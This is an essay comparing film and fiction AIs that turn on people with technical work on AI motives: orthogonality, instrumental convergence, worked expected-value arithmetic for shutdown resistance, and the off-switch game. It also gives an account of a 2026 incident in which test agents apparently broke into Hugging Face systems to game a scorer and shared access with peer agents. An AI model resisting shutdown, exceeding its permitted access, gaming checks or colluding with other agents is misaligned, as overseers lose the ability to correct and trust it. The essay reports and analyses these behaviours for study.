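HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs a spaceship on the way to Jupiter and has no plan to improve humanity. Only HAL and three hibernating scientists on board know the purpose of the voyage. HAL predicts that a communications part will fail. The two waking astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. The astronauts shut themselves in a small pod, where they believe HAL cannot hear them, and agree to disconnect it if it proves faulty. HAL reads their lips through the pod's window.

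HAL then kills one astronaut outside the ship, turns off the life support of the three sleepers and refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back in. It tells Bowman that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it" and that it knows he and his colleague were planning to disconnect it. To HAL, these reasons amount to one, because it doesn't believe the mission can succeed without it.

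HAL's dialogue shows little sign of malice. It speaks politely throughout, shows no pleasure in the deaths, and tells Bowman it is afraid as he shuts it down. *AI might be watching you*, an Associated Press guide to AI films carried by ABC News, nonetheless describes HAL as "maliciously eliminating the astronauts". The sequel *2010* (1984) offers a further explanation. HAL's designer had built it to report information accurately, and it broke down because the White House and the National Security Council ordered it, without his knowledge, to conceal the purpose of the mission. On either account, HAL judges only the five people in its way and expresses no view of humanity as a whole.

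Skynet condemns everyone, but it has no lines in *The Terminator*. Viewers learn about it from Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from the future, who has the story second-hand: "They say it got smart." According to Reese, the military trusted the new defence computer to run everything, and it "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". A defence computer exists to identify enemies, and Skynet came to include its owners among them.

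In the second film, the reprogrammed Terminator gives a different account. Skynet began to learn very fast and became self-aware, and its operators panicked and tried to shut it down. Skynet fought back by firing at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies in America. The Associated Press combines the two versions into a single plot, as most people probably do from memory, but they give Skynet different grounds for attacking. In the first film, it classifies people as a threat, apparently without provocation. In the second, its operators move first, so the attack could be called self-defence, at least until Skynet goes on to hunt the survivors.

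In *Terminator 2*, John Connor, the boy the Terminator is protecting, watches two children pretend to shoot each other and asks whether the human race will survive. The Terminator answers that it is in people's nature to destroy themselves. VIKI might have said the same and concluded that it should take charge, but the Terminator draws no such conclusion and keeps guarding John, so a low opinion of humanity does not by itself make a fictional machine dangerous.

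### Machines that hate or despise people

Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" contains the purest hatred of any work in the table. The Cold War has turned into a third world war too complicated for people to manage, so the United States, Russia and China each build a vast underground computer to run it. One of these computers, AM, becomes conscious and absorbs the other two, in a merger like the one in *Colossus*. AM kills everyone except four men and a woman, whom it has kept alive for 109 years to torture.

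Ted, one of the five, explains AM's hatred. People gave AM a mind but nothing to do with it. It can think and create, but it cannot move about or belong anywhere, so it takes revenge on the species that made it. AM describes this hatred in a long speech, measuring it against its hundreds of millions of miles of circuits. Towards the end, Ted and the woman, Ellen, kill their companions to release them, and Ted then kills Ellen. AM turns him into a soft, slug-like creature that cannot harm itself, which is the state the title describes.

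AM hates people because they made it, not because it has judged them violent, wasteful or stupid, so better behaviour would not have saved them. It also needs them, since with the last five dead it would have nobody left to punish. This is why Ted's killings count as a kind of victory.

Agent Smith, in *The Matrix*, comes closer to a considered judgment. He tells his prisoner Morpheus that he has tried to classify the human species. He claims that mammals reach a balance with their surroundings, but that humans multiply until they use up every resource and then spread to another place, as a virus does. This leads to his remark about disease. His biology is poor, since many animals overrun their food supply, but he does offer a form of argument.

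Morpheus, not Smith, explains why the machines keep humanity captive. Earlier in the film, he says that people blackened the sky during a war, which nobody remembers who began, to cut the machines off from solar power. The machines now draw energy from human bodies. Smith's contempt is his own. He sends the other agents out of the room and takes out his earpiece before he admits that he hates the simulated world and its smell, and that he wants to get out. A viewer who remembers only his speech would attribute his opinion to all the machines, though he takes care to hide it from them.

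Ultron, in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, belongs partly with the protectors. The inventor Tony Stark designs it to defend the world so that the Avengers, a team of superheroes, can retire. Within minutes of waking, it searches human records and decides that the Avengers are an obstacle to peace. It later decides that humanity will deserve to survive only if it evolves, and tries to lift a city into the air and drop it with the force of an asteroid. One could describe this as peacekeeping orders taken to an absurd extreme, but Ultron also sneers at people and flies into a rage when an arms dealer compares it to Stark. By the end its goal has little to do with peace, and it looks forward to a world in which only metal is alive.

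In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, a phone assistant called Pal resents what people did with its mind, as AM does, but the film plays this motive for comedy. Pal is furious when the head of its company publicly replaces it with a new line of robots. It complains that it gave people knowledge and a way to see their families, and that they poked and swiped at it in return. The Associated Press quotes the company head's belated conclusion that it was a bad thing to give people's data to a hyper-intelligent AI as part of an unregulated monopoly.

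### Machines that pass no verdict

In *WarGames*, humans themselves judge humanity unfit. A surprise drill shows that many missile officers will not turn their launch keys when ordered to. Engineers at the North American air defence command therefore remove the officers and connect the launch system to a computer called WOPR, which continuously plays war games and learns from them. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, dials into WOPR by accident and chooses "Global Thermonuclear War".

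WOPR starts to play by showing the command centre Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines that don't exist, and the officers prepare to retaliate. They discover that the attack is false when bases that should have been hit report no damage. WOPR continues because it has not yet won, and begins guessing the launch codes one character at a time. Nobody dares to unplug it, because the missile system would treat the loss of the computer as an attack and fire.

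David and the computer's designer, Falken, stop WOPR by having it play noughts and crosses against itself. Every game ends in a draw. WOPR then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner and gives up the codes. "A strange game," it says. "The only winning move is not to play." This is its only verdict, and it concerns nuclear war rather than humanity.

The autopilot AUTO in *WALL-E* also acts without an opinion about what people deserve. Centuries earlier, the company that evacuated humanity from a polluted Earth had decided that the planet was beyond saving and secretly instructed its ships never to return. When a living plant shows that life can grow there again, the captain wants to go home, but AUTO locks him in his quarters because nobody has cancelled the order. The captain ends the dispute by switching AUTO to manual control.

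Both machines endanger people by carrying out an instruction in circumstances that its writers did not foresee, and neither acts out of a grudge. *WarGames* has no speech about human failings, though the danger is as great as in *The Terminator*.

### Releases of 2025 and 2026

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (May 2025) is the Entity, an AI that began as a tool of digital sabotage and has since spread through the world's networks. It takes control of the nuclear powers' arsenals one after another. It plans to launch all the weapons while it shelters in a secure data vault in South Africa, but the hero, Ethan Hunt, traps it on its way there.

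The plot explains how the Entity will survive a nuclear war much better than why it wants one. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article by a data analyst who had just seen the film, notes that the characters debate the master plan in scene after scene, and complains that a plan is "about all it had". The analyst was criticizing a dull villain, but having little beyond a plan also makes the Entity hard to place among machines that judge humanity, because it never makes a case against people that anyone could answer.

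Machines that judge the whole human species have not disappeared from fiction, but other recent films have moved further from them. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), a military android built with stolen technology turns on the people who control it, and the murderous doll of the first film fights on the human side. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), a program created as an expendable soldier disobeys because it wants to go on living. *Mercy* (2026) does have an AI judge, but it tries one detective for the murder of his wife.

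### How many films show AI as a danger

A list of famous cases like the one above over-represents memorable villains. Several people have tried to count more systematically, but their results differ noticeably because they count different things.

In May 2026, the technology scholar Andrew Maynard published the broadest recent list of films in which AI is central to the plot. Future of Being Human's *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* covers 169 films from 1927 to 2026, from 31 countries and in 21 languages. He sorted them by the kind of future they show. He classed 32 per cent as dystopian, meaning that people suffer in a world substantially worse than the present and AI has helped make it so. Another 22 per cent show "continuation", a world much like ours with AI added, and 12 per cent show "protopia", in which life gradually improves. The dystopian share has fallen over the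 century. Of the five countries or regions he compared, the United States had the least dystopian films.

Maynard's figure of 32 per cent for dystopian films excludes those in which machines defeat, displace or exterminate humanity. Many people would call such futures dystopian, but he counts them separately as "supersession", one of his eight categories. Supersession can account for at most 22 per cent of the films, because continuation is the second-largest category, so dystopia and supersession together could make up anywhere from 32 to 54 per cent. His headline claim that most of the films are not purely dystopian holds under his definitions, but it does not establish that most of them are hopeful.

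Maynard's scheme classifies the future a film depicts, so a story in which heroes defeat a murderous computer and life returns to normal could count as "continuation". He therefore separately coded whether each film presents its AI as a risk, a benefit, neutral or complex, and found that some films combine a risky AI with an unchanged future.

Maynard acknowledges that his categories are subjective and that another viewer might classify a film differently. He worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which he describes as a "not-always-reliable research assistant", though he says he checked its work at every step. He does not consider the result a publication-quality study, and it has not been peer reviewed. He has published the full list and his method, so anyone who disagrees with a classification can change it and recalculate the results.

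Stat Significant's analyst trained a model to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries, identify films with an AI character and classify that character as friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films of the 2020s and is the villain in about half of the films that feature it. That proportion has stayed level for seventy years. This does not contradict the decline in dystopias that Maynard describes, because a film in which the AI villain is defeated need not be dystopian.

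The article overstates the result when it describes it as a roughly 50 per cent chance that an AI will "seek our annihilation", because a robot that murders one person also counts as a foe, as does a computer that helps a bank robber. The model also worked from summaries, which give only a few words to a character such as the Terminator in the second film, a protector in a plot full of hostile machines.

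Saffari and colleagues tagged 108 different robots from 134 screen titles by appearance, intelligence and behaviour, counting computers without a body as robots. Of the 59 that play a servant or assistant, 49 (83 per cent) stay loyal to their owners.

Saffari and colleagues generally chose films for their current popularity and required only a score above 5 out of 10 on the film database IMDb. *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about AI, wrongly describes this sample as the 134 "most highly rated" science fiction films on IMDb. Saffari and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the films are in English and that they left out Japanese animation. A third of the films came from the five years before the study, and fewer than 6 per cent from before 1980.

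The list of machines has some surprising gaps. It includes HAL, VIKI and Skynet but omits Colossus and the computer from *WarGames*. It includes the flying Sentinels from *The Matrix* but not Agent Smith, and Stark's assistant F.R.I.D.A.Y. from *Avengers: Age of Ultron* but not Ultron. These omissions may not change the loyalty figure, because most of the missing villains are not servants, but they make the list a poor guide to how often machines threaten humanity.

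Researchers' counts of AI films vary depending on whether AI has to be the subject of a film or only appear in it. In a study published in a management journal in June 2025, Peiro, Loup and Aroles searched IMDb for all the films that deal with AI and found 113. Maynard has half as many again, and a collection in which 15 per cent of recent mainstream films feature an AI must contain far more.

None of these counts records the grounds on which a machine acts, so they don't show how many films contain a machine that finds humanity wanting, as opposed to one that malfunctions, obeys a criminal or wants to stay switched on. Someone could find out by recoding Maynard's list with the grounds in the table as categories. Until then, the claim that the judging machine is a common figure rests on a few very famous examples.

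### Why a count of titles is not a count of viewers

A count of titles gives every film the same weight, even though audiences can differ greatly in size. *Colossus* took less than half a million dollars. *WarGames* took $124.6 million worldwide, including $79.6 million in the United States and Canada, where it was the fifth most successful film of 1983. Its North American takings were about 160 times those of *Colossus*. Even if a ticket cost twice as much in 1983 as in 1970, around 80 people paid to see *WarGames* for each person who paid to see *Colossus*.

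One of these two films ends with a computer ruling the world, so that ending accounts for half the titles but less than 1 per cent of the combined takings. The rest of the money went to the film in which the computer learns that nuclear war is pointless and proposes chess. A researcher should count titles to learn what film-makers imagined, but takings are a far better guide to what cinema audiences saw.

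Weighting by audience could sometimes make the picture bleaker. *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a machine tries to wipe out humanity, took about $1.4 billion worldwide, more than ten times as much as *WarGames* without adjusting for inflation. One film of that size can outweigh dozens of small, gentle stories about robot companions. Maynard notes of his own figures that a dystopian Hollywood blockbuster probably has much more influence than a small independent film. His finding that American films are the least dystopian could therefore change, or even reverse, if the films were weighted by audience.

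Audience size also affects which version of a verdict people know. *The Terminator* took about $78 million, and its first sequel took more than $500 million. Far more cinema-goers therefore heard the sequel's explanation, that Skynet attacked because its operators tried to shut it down, than Reese's explanation in the first film, that it decided everybody was a threat.

*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) considers only films with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb, which excludes films that hardly anyone has seen. The nine films chosen include a group of dark live-action stories that the article links to pessimism about technology. The article offers the nine films as illustrations, and they are too few to yield a meaningful percentage. Stat Significant measured a film's influence by how often other Wikipedia articles link to it, which reflects the interests of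 Wikipedia's writers as well as the size of the film's audience.

Box-office takings are also an imperfect measure of audience size. They rise with ticket prices, count a fan who goes four times as four people, and leave out television, video and streaming, where many viewers first saw the older films. The stories "With Folded Hands" and "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" have no box-office takings. Magazine circulation would understate how many people encountered Williamson's humanoids, because the American network NBC also broadcast a radio version of "With Folded Hands" in its *Dimension X* series, which is discussed in Tangent Online's *Dimension X — “With Folded Hands” by Jack Williamson*.

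## Why a machine would act against people, in the stories and in technical work

The computer in *WarGames* and the autopilot in *WALL-E* endanger people without having any opinion of them. Researchers who warn about AI usually have that kind of machine in mind, one that acts against people because they are in the way of its goal or have something it can use. Ultron and Agent Smith, by contrast, have judged humanity and despise it.

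The researchers' argument depends on a capable machine having a goal that people's interests can obstruct, not on the machine hating anyone. Someone who knows only the hostile machines in the stories may decide that a computer could never hate us and stop worrying.

### Reading human motives into machines

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, used Agent Smith to illustrate anthropomorphism, the mistake of expecting human characteristics in something that is not human. Smith at first seems cool and expressionless, but when he tells Morpheus how much humanity disgusts him, his face shows the expression that people everywhere make when disgusted. Nothing about being a computer program would give Smith that feeling or that expression.

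He traces the habit to evolution. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another person, and the easiest way to predict another person is to imagine oneself in their place. This works because human brains are so alike. People hardly notice the likeness, so no anthropologist would report as a discovery that a new tribe eats food and uses tools. The method becomes unreliable with a machine that may share none of these traits.

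Yudkowsky's other example comes from the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed that a giant insect would too. A screenwriter who is ashamed of human wars may similarly assume that any sufficiently intelligent observer would condemn humanity for them.

Anthropomorphism can also make people too hopeful. They may expect a machine to be grateful to its makers, or to become kinder as it becomes cleverer. Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies to friendly robots in films as much as to hostile ones. Some machines could still have human motives. A digital copy of a human brain might inherit some, and language models might imitate the characters in the human writing they learn from.

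### Why a clever machine could have almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the warning into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, almost every point represents a possible agent.

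Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent can apply that skill to any goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi or making paperclips. He thinks such goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values, which are far more complicated.

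Bostrom's thesis that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal faces the objection that such a machine would work out what is right and then do it. The AI researcher Mark Waser argued along these lines in 2008, claiming that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Bostrom replies by citing the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without some desire. The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong, because a machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral facts.

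Part of this reply depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence. No definition can settle whether the broad understanding a machine would need to outwit people also brings moral understanding. Still, the optimist has the harder case to make, because even if intelligence often comes with good motives, a single powerful exception could do great harm.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals an intelligent machine could have, so it cannot be used to predict which goals engineers will actually produce. Bostrom notes that it also does not imply that someone who knows how to build such a machine could easily give it a chosen goal.

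### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro had already argued that a machine with a harmless goal could do harm, using the example of a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, he predicted that a powerful enough chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since more computing power would help it play better. Because its goal does not involve people, it would have no reason to avoid hurting them.

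Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent has a reason to keep its present goals because it judges the future by them. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate pi can foresee that it will calculate less if engineers give it a new goal, so it has a reason to resist correction as well as shutdown.

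Bostrom notes in a footnote that people might be threats to such a machine and that they "certainly constitute physical resources". Skynet in the first *Terminator* film treats people as threats. The machines in *The Matrix* treat them as resources by using their bodies for power, although human bodies would be a very poor source of it. Both motives are therefore closer to the technical argument than Agent Smith's speech is. AM, the computer in Ellison's story, is much further from that argument because it keeps its last five victims alive only to make them suffer.

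A small calculation shows why a machine needs no hostility to act against people. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to the machine and failing is worth 0. There is a 0.3 probability that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. It can prevent this, but the effort will subtract 0.05 from the value of its outcome.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
- If it disables the switch, it expects 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

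The machine gains 0.25 by resisting shutdown. This figure depends on the value of the task, the risk of shutdown and the value lost in preventing it, but not on whether people are wicked, stupid or inferior. With the same values, the result is the same for any task. The machine doesn't need to value its own life either, because shutdown matters to it only as a way of failing at the task.

The same calculation can also favour obedience. If the risk of shutdown were only 0.04, leaving the switch alone would have an expected value of 0.96 and disabling it 0.95, so the machine would do nothing. A designer could also add a penalty of 0.3 for resisting. At the original risk of shutdown, resisting would then have an expected value of 0.65, less than the 0.7 for leaving the switch alone. Omohundro allows for this by defining a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".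 But the penalty has to cover every way the machine might avoid shutdown, and a clever machine may find one its designers overlooked.

Giving the machine a modest task may not help either. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might use more resources to check the number repeatedly, since each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. If it has nothing better to do and checking has no downside, it never has a reason to stop.

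Even the word "drive" can mislead. Bostrom dislikes it because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He points out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro said in his talk that the chess robot would behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess. This comparison conveys the danger quickly, but it gives the robot the kind of personality that Yudkowsky had warned against.

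Convergence does not give machines a human fear of death. Software can copy itself to other computers, so losing one computer may matter little to it as long as something continues to pursue the goal. HAL dies like a person, telling Bowman that he is afraid as he loses his mind, but a program that had copied itself to another computer would have much less reason to plead.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied the argument to current methods in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow an AI rather than design it. Engineers adjust an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, but they do not write its goals and cannot reliably identify them afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it persistent, but the goals it pursues may be strange by-products of the training. They compare this with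 human evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, though people now manufacture sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

The machine Yudkowsky and Soares describe kills people for the same reasons as Bostrom's: they are in its way, or it has another use for the matter they are made of. But their scenario doesn't require anyone to make the mistake of ordering paperclips. Engineers could choose a sensible goal, train for it carefully and still get a machine that pursues a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain of disaster than Bostrom was in 2012. Their certainty depends on how far the goals produced by training will differ from the intended ones. The comparison with evolution illustrates such a difference but doesn't measure it for AI.

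### A machine that lets people switch it off

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some later writers held that a machine would have no reason to object to being switched off unless somebody had programmed it to value its own survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then complete the task.

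Russell and his colleagues then looked for a kind of goal that would remove the incentive to resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that aims to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. The machine moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows what the action is worth to her, either lets it go ahead or presses the off-switch.

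Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to people and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine lets people decide, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore best achieves its own goal by leaving the off switch in working order.

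The result depends on how sure the machine is and how often it thinks people make mistakes. In the table, the same action is worth +10 or −20, and the last column assumes people make the wrong choice one time in five.

| Machine's belief that the action is good | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Let people decide, if they never err | Let people decide, if they err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
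| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

A machine that is 90 per cent sure that its action is right still gains by first asking people who never err. If they err one time in five, it does slightly better by acting without asking. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by asking even people who never err, because they would only tell it what it already believes. If it expects them to make any mistakes, it does worse by asking.

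Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general form of this. Let *U* be what the action is worth to the person and π(*U*) the probability that she lets it go ahead. The machine's incentive to defer is the difference between what it expects from waiting and what it expects from its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E is the average over everything the machine thinks possible. If the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action might be good or might be bad. The paper compares this to a standard result about information, that someone who is free to ignore advice cannot expect to lose by hearing it.

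The machine has to treat people's decision whether to press the switch as evidence about whether its action is good. If it assumes that people press at random, their decision gives it no evidence. With a 50 per cent chance of a press, and a machine that is 60 per cent sure the action is good, the expected value of waiting is −1, which is worse than switching itself off.

For people who sometimes err, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a second formula. It assumes that the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

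Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*)

The first term is the machine's uncertainty multiplied by the average rate at which the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its worth rises. The second is the strength of the machine's first guess multiplied by the probability that the person overrules it. The machine therefore has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the person has good judgment, and less when its first guess is strong and the person is likely to overrule it.

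The paper's example of someone who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear, and the toddler has little idea whether the car is doing it well. Both Colossus's defenders and VIKI compare people to children. If a machine accepted that comparison for every adult, the same reasoning would lead it to ignore everyone.

A low opinion of people can therefore affect a technical argument. In the off-switch game, that opinion takes the form of an estimate of how often people choose badly. A machine could make this estimate without contempt and without judging what people deserve, but it could still act as VIKI does after she decides that people cannot be trusted with their own survival.

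Designers cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that is more uncertain than the facts justify becomes less useful, because it waits when it could have helped. The loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from, so oversight may reduce its usefulness most in the complicated jobs where people most want oversight.

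Later work confirms that the machine's uncertainty matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this uncertainty as a move by Nature, which picks the value of the action by chance and shows it only to the person. This standard form also covers people whom the machine cannot trust to choose rationally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person communicate her preferences before the machine decides whether to defer, so the machine can learn from her message. The proof shows that a machine with no uncertainty will disable its switch if people are imperfect, but uncertainty alone does not guarantee that a machine will leave its switch working.

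### How close Colossus comes

*Colossus* was made four decades before Bostrom's paper, but the computer in the film does much of what his theory would lead one to expect. Its designers asked it to prevent war, and it does so without the limits they took for granted. It kills to protect its control, and it plans a complex on Crete that would give it more computing power. All of this follows from its goal of keeping the peace and doesn't require it to hate people.

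Colossus's certainty also fits the off-switch game. It has no doubt that its plan is good for people, and it expects them to choose badly. In the table, this is the bottom row and last column, where letting people decide reduces the payoff by 2. If Colossus had some doubt, it would have had a reason to show Forbin its forecasts and wait for his answer. The switch could still have been useful even if Colossus had known exactly what people want because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a person may know a fact that the machine doesn't.

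The film departs from the technical literature when Colossus claims that its superior judgement entitles it to obedience. The orthogonality thesis undermines this claim, because a superintelligence that cared only about calculating pi could make the same argument. Colossus may be far better than people at working out how to prevent a war, but that skill does not qualify it to decide how much freedom people should give up for peace.

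Colossus's interest in love is harder to classify. It predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and the scene plays as a proud ruler's wish for affection. Affection could also be another means of control, since people who love their ruler are unlikely to tamper with its missiles. But a machine that wanted love for that reason would not need to make this prediction in private to an enemy who has just lost and hates it. The line works because the audience recognises vanity, the sort of human trait that Yudkowsky warned people not to expect in a machine.

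Colossus's goal is also unusually close to what people want. It boasts of saving millions of lives, and peace would be no achievement if nobody were left to enjoy it, so it needs living people. The film is more hopeful on this point than Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who worry most about machines whose goals don't involve people at all. Those goals would give a machine no reason to keep anybody alive, even as subjects.

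### What drove OpenAI's agents

Until recently, people who debated machine motives had to rely on thought experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Coxon used the break-in as his example of misalignment.

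The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. An outside inquiry in August came to a different conclusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the work of two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

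The test required the agents to attack the software, but they already had another way to work out the flags. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 agents took part in the break-in, which seemed mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that agents also acted, less often, in the hope of finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining login credentials and infrastructure that they could share. He adds that they wanted to deceive a scoring program and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Neither he nor METR reports contempt for people, or a wish to harm Hugging Face, among the agents' reasons.

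This is largely what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Passing a test is as harmless a goal as winning at chess, but information, access and computing resources are useful for almost any goal. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so the cause was not a missing moral concept. One agent made an estimate much like the calculation about the chess robot's switch. It considered tampering with the scoring, but dropped the idea after putting the chance that this would help at under 5 per cent and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent.

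Other behaviour fits Bostrom's theory less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". A machine that cared only about its own score would not have done this. Some of these agents had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. But one agent, preparing a test whose result it would never see, described its action as altruistic. Bostrom's theory allows for an agent that gives up its own run for a goal it shares with others, but it does not explain how agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately came to share a goal.

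The circumstances of the test also limit what the case can show. Mistakes in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete honestly. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the inquiry's page on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader argues that ExploitGym itself was an important cause, because it told agents to hack and then left many of them with no legitimate way to succeed. Another calls the incident a case of "backchaining from a not especially interesting goal", or working backwards from a dull goal to whatever steps would achieve it.

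These two explanations are compatible. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for forbidden means, and the theory describes what it will look for. But the incident is weaker evidence about agents whose tasks are possible. It also shows that an agent's goal does not fully determine what it does, since the same discussion quotes an agent that saw the attack in progress, called it malicious and decided not to join.

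The evidence on motive is good but incomplete. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential material. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise. The investigators could not run experiments on the model responsible for most of the activity. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that model had played a small part in the attack. Their remit did not cover how the motives arose in training. One reader in the LessWrong discussion argued that an inquiry on these terms could not be called independent, and others criticised its narrow scope and limited access.

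### Do trained systems have goals in this sense?

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, it should try to stay on. Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, yet people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to shout at him. The serious dispute is about the premise rather than the logic, because a trained system may not have a goal in the way that the chess robot does.

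*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that an algorithm's goal means nothing outside the set of options it searches. An ordinary chess program compares moves on a board. Stopping someone from unplugging the computer is not a chess move, so the program will never consider it, however well it plays.

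The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that skill alone does not produce the behaviour Omohundro describes. His robot also has to know that it has a plug, what happens when somebody pulls it, and how to prevent that. No system in 2008 came close to knowing all this. The agents at OpenAI in 2026 worked on computers with a very wide range of possible actions and found some that nobody had meant to make available, so the objection now applies much less to agents than to narrow programs.

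A more difficult objection is that even if the system can act in the world, it doesn't maximise anything. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour, which may leave a system with a loose collection of habits that change with the situation rather than one fixed goal that it will defend against its makers. The agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face could be an example.

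Omohundro's reply comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel. An agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as though it were maximising some consistent measure of value, which economists call a utility function. He argues that competitors will exploit inconsistent agents, and that a machine able to improve itself will remove its inconsistencies before anyone can exploit them.

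Bostrom agrees with only part of this. An agent that never meets anyone able to exploit it loses little by being inconsistent, and consistency takes effort. The economic argument also leaves open what the machine will value. A machine whose main goal was to follow its users' instructions, including an instruction to stop, could be perfectly consistent. The argument is therefore a reason to expect more consistent goals in more capable systems, but it does not show that those goals will be dangerous.

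Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on long and difficult tasks favours whatever keeps going when the first attempt fails, and that this persistence is enough to cause trouble even if the system's goal can't be reduced to a neat formula. The Hugging Face case partly supports them, since the agents kept looking for new routes for days. It does not show that the agents would have kept the same goal outside the test, or defended it if OpenAI had tried to change it. The dispute over fixed goals depends mostly on evidence about those two questions, which were outside the agreed scope of the August inquiry.

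The off-switch game assumes that the machine makes only one decision and that the off-switch is its only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Colossus, with sensors all over the world, would have had many such sources. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated interactions between the machine and the person for later work, and acknowledges that in real life the two are unlikely to start from beliefs that both know.

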